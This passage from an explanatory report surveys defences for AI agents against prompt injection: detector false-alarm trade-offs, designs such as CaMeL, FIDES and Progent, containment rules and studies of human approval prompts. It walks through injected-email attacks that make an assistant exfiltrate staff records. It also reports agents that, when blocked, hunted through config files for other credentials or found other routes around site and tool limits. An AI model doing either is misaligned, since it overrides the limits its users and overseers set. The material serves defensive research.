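Catching all 100 attacks would barely change this, because there would still be almost 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones. When attacks are rare, a developer therefore makes alarms more trustworthy by reducing false alarms than by catching the last few attacks.

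The effect of these false alarms depends on what the filter does with flagged documents. If it blocks them, the user loses about 10,000 legitimate documents. If it sends them to a further check that takes one second per document, checking those 10,000 takes under three hours of computing. Kale and Vishwanath made a similar estimate but assumed that 1% of tool results contained attacks, which they say is higher than estimates for web pages and close to the rate for résumés. At the default threshold, their standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to the further check, which would take about 88 hours. The probe with better training data would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

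### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. Shire and Kim tested Protect AI's detector at two thresholds, using a general set of attacks and 1,472 harmless texts that mention subjects such as security or system prompts:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless security-related texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 85.8% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
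| 0.002 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 32.2% |

The lower threshold cut misses by 5.5 percentage points but raised false alarms on these texts by 10.6 points. The texts are unusually difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the detector would flag ordinary email.

Sometimes no threshold is good enough. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless security-related ones taken from public collections. They tried every threshold, and none kept overall accuracy high while flagging 10% or less of the harmless security-related prompts. In one training run, 32% of the harmless security-related texts scored 0.9 or more, so a slightly higher threshold would not have let them through.

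Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this kind of over-blocking. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text to find words that are more typical of attacks, such as "ignore", and had people check the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. Every alarm on NotInject is therefore a false alarm. The researchers also tested each filter on ordinary harmless text and on real attacks:

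| Filter | NotInject sentences allowed | Ordinary harmless texts allowed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly all the attacks but allowed only three of the 339 harmless sentences. In Shire and Kim's newer test, Prompt Guard 2 caught just 37% of attacks.

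PIGuard's training includes a step to reduce over-blocking. After a first round of training, the researchers gave the filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flagged revealed a bias. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and the researchers added them to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it allowed rose from 64% to 87%, and it also caught slightly more attacks.

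Results on NotInject may overstate how well this method works, because a language model wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences from lists of suspicious words. Shire and Kim tried a similar remedy on their own detectors. It nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless prompts that researchers had written for the test, but the false alarm rate on prompts from public collections remained far above 10%.

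### What a filter adds to a trained model

Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension are useful here because they compare the same models with and without filters. The classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the prompt, looking for commands in places such as hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. An automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques had 100 attempts in each test environment:

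| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These are shares of individual attacks, so the 1.4% for Opus 4.5 could mean one success in most environments or many successes in a few. Anthropic considers a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk. The old safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5, so a filter does not guarantee much protection. With the improved safeguards, even the small Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Anthropic also changed what happens after an alarm, so better detection may not explain the whole improvement. It did not report how many legitimate pages the classifiers flagged.

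In March 2026, OpenAI objected that spotting a developed attack is as hard as spotting a lie. This objection is about a different kind of attack. The sender of the restructuring email claimed to be following up on materials the employee had mentioned at a meeting the previous Thursday. A filter could not detect that this was false without information about the meeting. OpenAI concludes that developers should also limit the harm a manipulated agent can do.

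Defenders of filters can reply that most attackers won't take this much trouble, and that stopping simple, common attacks is still worthwhile. Tests by Zhu and colleagues partly support this. With GPT-4o, a small text classifier cut the success rate of a crude command to ignore previous instructions from 5.56% to zero. Against a more elaborate message that included the user's name, the rate fell from 51% to 8%. But the classifier also raised false alarms on 62% of harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise found text filters efficient but unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

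The reply is also weaker than it was, because OpenAI reports that newer models have become less vulnerable to crude commands. A filter that catches only those may be blocking attacks that the agent would have refused anyway. The better measure is how many it catches of the attacks that the agent would have obeyed. Kale and Vishwanath measured this and found that, in applications it had been trained on, their improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, with the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results. Those attacks came from AgentDojo's fixed templates, though, and Anthropic's attacker used techniques that were already known to work. Neither result is strong evidence of how a filter would perform against a patient attacker who writes a plausible office email and revises it until it gets through.

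## The view that rules outside the model should decide

An attacker can keep rewriting an email until a filter or a model misjudges it. People who favour external rules therefore want ordinary code to decide which actions are allowed, so that the decision doesn't depend on the email's wording or its effect on the model.

Narisetty and colleagues argue for this view from the history of computer security. In the 1990s, attackers fed programs more data than they had room for, and the excess overwrote the memory that controlled what the program did next. Later, attackers posted scripts in website comments, and other visitors' browsers ran them. In both cases, as with SQL injection, commands and data shared one channel. Engineers dealt with the memory problem by checking the length of inputs and by stopping processors from executing memory that holds data. They contained the browser problem by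 encoding visitors' text so that browsers only display it, and by limiting where scripts may come from. None of these fixes requires recognising an attack, which is why Narisetty and colleagues say that "detection lost and structure won". Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its tools on this principle, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

Language models lack a parser like a database's, so newer designs add structure later, at the tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a tool call, unlike the model's reasoning, has a fixed form that ordinary code can check exactly. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that an exact check matters because an attacker's job is to find the attacks a detector misses. He therefore considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure.

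The analogy with databases is imperfect, because a developer who writes a parameterised query already knows what the query should do, while an agent's task depends on what the user wants that day. Somebody therefore has to write rules for what the agent should do, and the check can be no better than those rules.

### Three older ideas

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might write a program to take it over. The resulting report introduced the reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements: every access must go through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. For the email assistant, this means that no tool may bypass the check and that nothing in an email can change the rules. The third requirement is a reason not to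 use a language model as the check.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explains why test scores alone don't satisfy people who hold this view. It discusses "tiger teams" that tried to break into standard commercial systems and into systems supposedly modified to make them secure. Every known team had succeeded. Anderson argued that even if one had failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so much on the team's skill.

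Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, includes least privilege among its design principles. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. An assistant summarising an inbox needs to read mail but not to send it.

The last idea is an integrity rule that Biba published in 1977. In a simple version, every source of text has a level of 1 if it is trusted and 0 if it isn't. Write I(s) for the agent's current level, I(d) for the level of a piece of data, and I(a) for the level that an action requires. The rule has two parts:

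- Reading: after the agent reads d, its level I(s) becomes min( I(s), I(d) ).
- Acting: the agent may take action a only if I(s) ≥ I(a).

The assistant starts at level 1 because it has read only the employee's request. Reading the restructuring email, which has level 0, lowers the assistant to min(1, 0) = 0. Sending mail requires level 1, so the check blocks it. Reading something trusted afterwards doesn't raise the level, since min(0, 1) is still 0. The assistant can get permission only through a trusted channel, for example if the employee confirms the action.

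Under this rule, a harmless email from a stranger lowers the assistant's level as much as an attack does, so if the employee asks for a summary of the inbox to be sent to a manager, the check will block that too. Most of the work in this field has gone into designs that keep the protection while blocking fewer ordinary requests.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent in two. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes things between them, and it never shows the privileged model any untrusted text. The inbox summary would go like this:

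1. The controller gives the employee's request to the privileged model, which asks for the messages.
2. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1, and the controller passes the actual messages to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model reads the restructuring email. It may be fooled and write a command to fetch the staff records, but it has no tools, so the controller just stores its output as $VAR2.
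5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the employee.

At step 4 the command becomes text in a variable, and the model that could act on it never reads that variable. No component rejects the command. Willison allows one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

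Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. Later researchers still built on it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies related patterns to ten case studies, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents.

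### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in the dual-model pattern. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the staff list to whoever is organising the restructuring, whose address is in the latest email. The privileged model plans the steps without reading that email, but the quarantined model has to read it to find the address. If the latest email is from the attacker, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the steps the employee asked for, but sends the list to the attacker.

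Their system, CaMeL, closes this hole. According to Willison, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python before anything reads the email. For this request, the program would look roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the organiser's address", email)
staff   = get_staff_list()
send_email(recipient = address, attachment = staff)
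```

A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time and tracks which values came from which others. The email came from outside, so the interpreter marks `email` as untrusted. It marks `address` as untrusted too, because the quarantined model extracted it from `email`. The third line runs normally, but before running the fourth, the interpreter applies the rule for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is already trusted under the user's policies, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter stops at this line and can ask the employee to approve the recipient.

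The program for the original summary request contains no `send_email` line, and nothing in an email can add one. The attack is harder to stop when the user has asked the assistant to send something. The decision may then rest with an employee who is expecting an unfamiliar address and may well approve it.

The marks, called capabilities, can also record who may read a value. The split also benefits privacy, because the company that provides the planning model receives only the user's request, and a smaller model on the user's own machine could read the emails.

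According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's main result was completing 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Both figures are for OpenAI's o3 model under attack, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. A loss of seven percentage points is small for a design that rebuilds the whole agent. However, Wang and colleagues warn that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because these mostly leave out tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads. A program written in advance is least suited to such tasks.

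The DeepMind researchers who built CaMeL say it has not solved prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain the security policies, and they may start approving everything if they are asked for approval too often.

### FIDES: checking labels before each action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, so the model can still choose each step after the previous one. Every message, tool result and argument carries a label with an integrity part, which is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality part, which is the set of people who may read the data.

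When the software combines data, it also combines the labels. Anything that draws on an untrusted source becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. The software can't tell which parts of the conversation influenced the model's output, so it assumes all of them did.

Before any tool call runs, ordinary code can check two conditions:

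- Integrity: if the tool has serious consequences, the choice of tool and all its arguments must have the label T.
- Confidentiality: if the call sends out data that the set of people S may read, and the set R will receive it, then R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is an authorised reader.

Suppose the assistant reads the restructuring email directly and follows the instructions in it. The conversation is now labelled U, for untrusted. The model requests the staff records, and this call may run if the developer doesn't class lookups as consequential. The records arrive with a label listing their authorised readers, say the employee and the personnel department. The model then tries to email them to the outsider. The check blocks this call on both grounds: the request comes from an untrusted conversation, and the outsider is not an authorised reader. The software returns a message that the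 call broke a policy, and the model can go back to the summary.

Without the first condition, an email could still make the assistant send an unwanted message to a colleague, though the second would limit what the message could contain.

So far this is Biba's rule with an extra condition on readers, and it has the same drawback that an agent can no longer take most actions after reading one email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but only when the data would lower the conversation's trust level or make it more confidential. A trusted field such as a transaction date can stay visible while the software hides the free text next to it. Developers can also write finer rules. For example, the mail tool could require a trusted recipient but accept a message body that draws on a web search.

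Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the last three emails, the agent has to find out whether there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer this question, with software restricting the answer to true or false. The planning model then reads the answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

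Strictly speaking, the answer is untrusted, so the integrity condition should block the next step. Costa and colleagues add the type of the data to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false value while refusing an untrusted sentence. A true-or-false value can't carry an instruction to email the staff records, but an attacker can still choose the value, for example by filling the calendar with fake meetings. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the value controls.

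Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy check let 21 through, and with the check it let none through. An ordinary agent with the same check also let none through, so the purpose of the variables is to keep the agent useful. These are the shares of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

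| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no check | Ordinary agent with check | FIDES with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the check on, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel, where the policy let many tools run even in an untrusted conversation and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the FIDES travel score to 68% and doubled the average lead. Both models are now very old, so the design can probably do more with a current one than the table shows. But many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

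The figure of zero means only that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own code still counted some attacks as successful, including three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and discounted them. In some, the policy had blocked the call but AgentDojo still recorded a success. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link, or the attack only changed some text. Either of the last two outcomes might still be enough for an attacker.

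The labels were also unusually good. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real mailbox.

### Progent: a list of permitted calls

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, applies least privilege to tool calls and doesn't track where data came from. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a particular tool, with conditions on its arguments. For the inbox summary, one rule is enough:

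```
policy for "summarise my inbox":
    allow read_emails when folder = "inbox"

before every tool call:
    if a forbid rule matches the tool and its arguments: block
    else if an allow rule matches: run the call
    else: block, and tell the model why
```

The assistant calls `read_emails` with the folder set to "inbox", and the call runs. The restructuring email then leads the model to try to look up the staff records. No rule covers that tool, so the code reaches its last line, which blocks the call before the assistant collects any records. If the model tries to send an email, the same line blocks that call. The error message restates the user's task, and the model can then finish the summary.

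In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools by default. If a developer wrongly put the staff lookup in that group, the assistant would get the records but still couldn't email them.

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Some tasks need new permissions partway through. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The list's tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack. The need for Slack becomes clear only when the agent reads the list, and an attacker could use an email to request new permissions in the same way.

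Progent lets the language model propose changes but uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to classify them. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it, and the change then needs approval from a person or from settings chosen in advance. An attack that fools the policy-writing model can therefore get no further than a request for approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow.

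An organisation can also add fixed rules that take priority over any task policy. Such a rule can forbid all mail to outside addresses, but it can't single out mail containing text the agent copied from staff records, because Progent checks only each call's tool name and arguments.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand brought the rate to zero.

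The 1.0% comes from a test in which the software approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement gives no protection in that case, so the figure mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which suggests the reviewing would be manageable, at least for tasks like these.

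Progent also made attacks less successful against models that already resisted most of them. Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 6.8% by itself and 0.5% with Progent. For the 70-billion-parameter model trained with the improved SecAlign method, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Developers can therefore combine external rules with training.

### What the designs guarantee

None of these designs guarantees that the model will refuse a bad command. Each guarantees something about what can happen if it doesn't, under certain conditions:

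| Design | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses tool calls | The controller has no leaks, and the user's own messages are trustworthy |
| CaMeL | An email can't add steps to the plan, and the interpreter applies the policy to every value the plan uses | The policies are right, and the interpreter knows which sources to trust |
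| FIDES | No tool call runs if it breaks the policy on integrity or readers | The labels and policies are right, and the system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy |
| Progent | The set of permitted calls never grows without approval | The first policy is right, approvers are careful, and every tool call goes through the check |

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues also prove a more formal property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, have the same public values but may have different secret ones. Let g be the combined effect of the agent's tool calls in a particular run. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public values too, which means the calls don't copy anything secret to a public place. The proof doesn't cover what someone might infer about the secrets by watching which calls the agent makes.

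The guarantees hold only under certain conditions. All four designs trust the user's own request, so an employee who pastes in a stranger's text gives that text the employee's authority. Labels can also be wrong at the source. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, and that a forged data field could mislead any rule that relies on it. Policies can be wrong too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's check is deterministic, but its value depends on the policy being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

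Making every call go through the check is also harder than it sounds. One version of Progent runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, which makes it easy to adopt because nobody has to change the agent's code. But tools built into the agent bypass the proxy, and protecting those requires a small change to the code. Anderson warned in 1972 that a system had little chance of becoming secure if its designers had not planned for security from the start.

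*APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and, for each argument, where its value may come from. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software tries to rebuild it from the contract and a record of earlier tool results. If a poisoned document has made the agent add a recipient to an email, the software cannot rebuild the call and blocks it.

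APEX also uses decoys, replacing some untrusted values that the task doesn't need with random tokens. If one of these tokens appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information it had no reason to use. The attack success rate was zero on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. APEX is guaranteed to reject every unauthorised action only if the contract matches what the user meant, the records of tool results are accurate, and the agent interprets the contract correctly where several values would fit. The first and third conditions still involve a language model's understanding of a request, even though ordinary code does the final check.

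APEX explicitly leaves out actions that the user has authorised but that still cause harm. For example, a user may ask an agent to answer an email using the earlier messages in the thread, and an attacker may have written one of them. The reply goes to the right recipient and uses the right source, but it may contain something false.

Progent and CaMeL don't cover attacks that only change text, such as a lie planted in a summary, and a FIDES policy that lets untrusted data into a summary has the same gap. Such a lie can cause the leak the rules were meant to prevent. If the summary says the personnel department needs the staff records at a new address by noon, the employee reading it may send them there manually.

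## The view that some bad commands will get through, so damage must be limited

Companies limit how much one deceived employee can give away because no company's staff catch every lie. In March 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to agents, using the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie to the worker; one might claim that an earlier refund never arrived. The company gives the worker rules for judging such claims but expects some lies to succeed, so it also uses software to cap the refunds each customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human in the agent's position would be subject to.

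Suppose an agent receives 200 fraudulent refund requests a month and approves 5% of them. Ten frauds succeed, and a cap of $50 per customer limits the loss to $500. If someone then finds a story that works every time, all 200 succeed, but the loss is still at most $10,000. Training lowers the number of successful frauds, and the cap, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, limits the loss from each one. A company that expects thousands of fake accounts would also need a cap on total refunds.

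David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says designers should assume that anyone who can get text into the agent's input may be able to use its tools, and should plan for the worst that person could do with them. David C wants ordinary code to constrain the agent's actions, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if the remaining risk is unacceptable for the system.

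### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to decide where limits should go. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The attacker needs both, so a developer can look for paths that connect them and block each one somewhere along its length.

For the email assistant, the inbox is a source because anyone can write to the employee, and the mail tool is a sink because it can send data out of the company. The staff lookup gives the attacker something to steal, but the attacker gains nothing until the records leave the company. The restructuring email needs the whole path, from inbox to model to staff lookup to mail tool. If the assistant can't send anything while it summarises the inbox, the theft fails even if the model tries to follow the email's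 instructions.

The channels through which an assistant can leak data are easy to overlook. An assistant without a mail tool can still leak data if it can load a web page or an image, because the address it requests can contain the data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products or features with leaks of this general type, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This is some evidence for the view, since vendors who needed a quick fix closed the channel instead of waiting for a model that would always refuse.

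### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't look up staff records, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Like Biba's rule, this restricts the assistant even after it reads a harmless email.

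Credentials, such as access tokens, prove to another system that the agent may use it. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a thief has little time to use it. A narrow one might open the mailbox but not the payroll system. Narrow credentials also matter when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens to try. Sophos describes a tool called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory, using operating system controls that the model can't override.

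A sandbox limits the files that programs can reach, and the developer can also block outbound network traffic so that even malicious code inside it can't send data out. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and that repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. Sandboxes also didn't protect the files inside them, so an agent could still delete the project it was working on.

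Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of those reports. In 130, the model had made a mistake, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. This strengthens the case for containment, because a limit on deleting files works the same way whether the agent is hijacked or mistaken.

A blocked agent may look for another route, so limits must cover the outcome and not just one path to it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had looked for other routes when blocked. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a restriction on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to its command line. Their file system, YoloFS, attaches each rule to the file, so the rule applies whatever command the agent uses.

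YoloFS also makes changes reversible. It holds them in a staging area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked reasonable to the agent, but the user could still reject them. Nobody can undo a leak, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file for the first time.

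### Checking addresses before the agent opens them

Safe Url, ChatGPT's check on data about to leave a conversation, deals with leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

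OpenAI instead checks the exact web address. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. The software lets the agent load an address automatically if it is in this record, because an address published independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the assistant followed the restructuring email and put an employee's name and home address into a link, that link would almost certainly not be in the record, so the software wouldn't load it automatically.

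Some legitimate links fail this check. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car search link that also reveals that the user lives in London. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation before opening any link to those sites.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this type of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An attacker may still leak small amounts of information through which public pages the agent loads. The check also works only in products that use it, and Rehberger had found an earlier version missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking data through the address. A page that passes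 may still contain lies or injected commands.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

By the same reasoning, Willison advised people who connect their own tools to an agent never to give it all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and external communication. A vendor can't prevent the combination, because it doesn't know which tools a user will add. A single tool may even provide all three, as did one connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which could read public bug reports and private code and publish changes.

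Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a more flexible version. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), or it can change things or communicate externally (C). If the task needs all three, the agent mustn't act without supervision. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one in the restructuring example:

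| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of everyone else's mail |
| B: sensitive systems or private data | It runs in a test environment without real data | Nearly all practical use |
| C: changes or external communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

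Removing A wouldn't stop the stranger who broke into the accountant's mailbox, because the accountant is a trusted sender. Removing C would stop the theft even then, as long as the outsider isn't on the list of trusted recipients.

Taken strictly, Willison's rule forbids some of the products people most want. These include an assistant that reads all incoming mail and replies by itself, a browser agent that visits arbitrary sites while logged in to the user's accounts, and a coding agent that reads public bug reports, works on private code and publishes the result. Meta's rule forbids the same products unless someone supervises them. It also forbids an agent that reads customers' messages and updates the company's order database unsupervised, even if the agent can't send anything outside. Willison's rule would allow that agent, because the rule covers data theft but not data damage.

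Meta's other examples show what agents can still do. A travel assistant can search the web and use the customer's details if a person confirms each booking. A research agent can browse freely and fill in forms if its browser isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent can change production systems if software filters everything it reads by author. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it may browse the web first, then lose external communication before it opens internal systems. The attacker's text could still be in the prompt then, so under Meta's definition of C the developer should also stop the agent from changing those systems.

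Meta says the rule targets the worst consequences of injection and doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answer. It also expects some popular products to fit the rule badly, such as background processes where nobody is available to approve anything.

### Human confirmation as a gate

Both Safe Url and the Rule of Two rely on a person for the hardest cases, and that person can also miss attacks and raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%.

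Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

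*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit or a need to keep moving, not because they trust it more. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Refusing can also be confusing. One practitioner refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

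Anthropic studied how often people reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing the study's purpose. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why the rate fell during a session.

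People outside software also approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those that went beyond the task 40% of the time. Another group first wrote its own standing rules, 114 of which, out of 140, were "ask me". When the assistant asked this group about unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them. Letting users write the rules did not give them better protection. None of the actions was an attack, however, and some, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed welcome.

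### What the prompt shows

Some approval prompts make it almost impossible for users to make a good decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask users to approve an action without giving any context, while others show a raw command that only technical users can judge. Even a programmer can't learn much from a prompt to run a setup script, because approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

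The danger may also lie in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send it. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary.

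Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
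| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though it took more time and led to a few more false alarms. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, because the estimated difference was about eight percentage points and the range of uncertainty included zero. Even with the best prompt, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through, in a short session where half the requests were unsafe. A developer who sees one attack among thousands of routine prompts would probably do worse.

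Asking users to confirm actions still has some value. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that let other browser extensions make Claude's Chrome extension read a user's Gmail. The security firm that found the flaw rated it high severity by default, but critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the extension read the email silently.

### Automated approval

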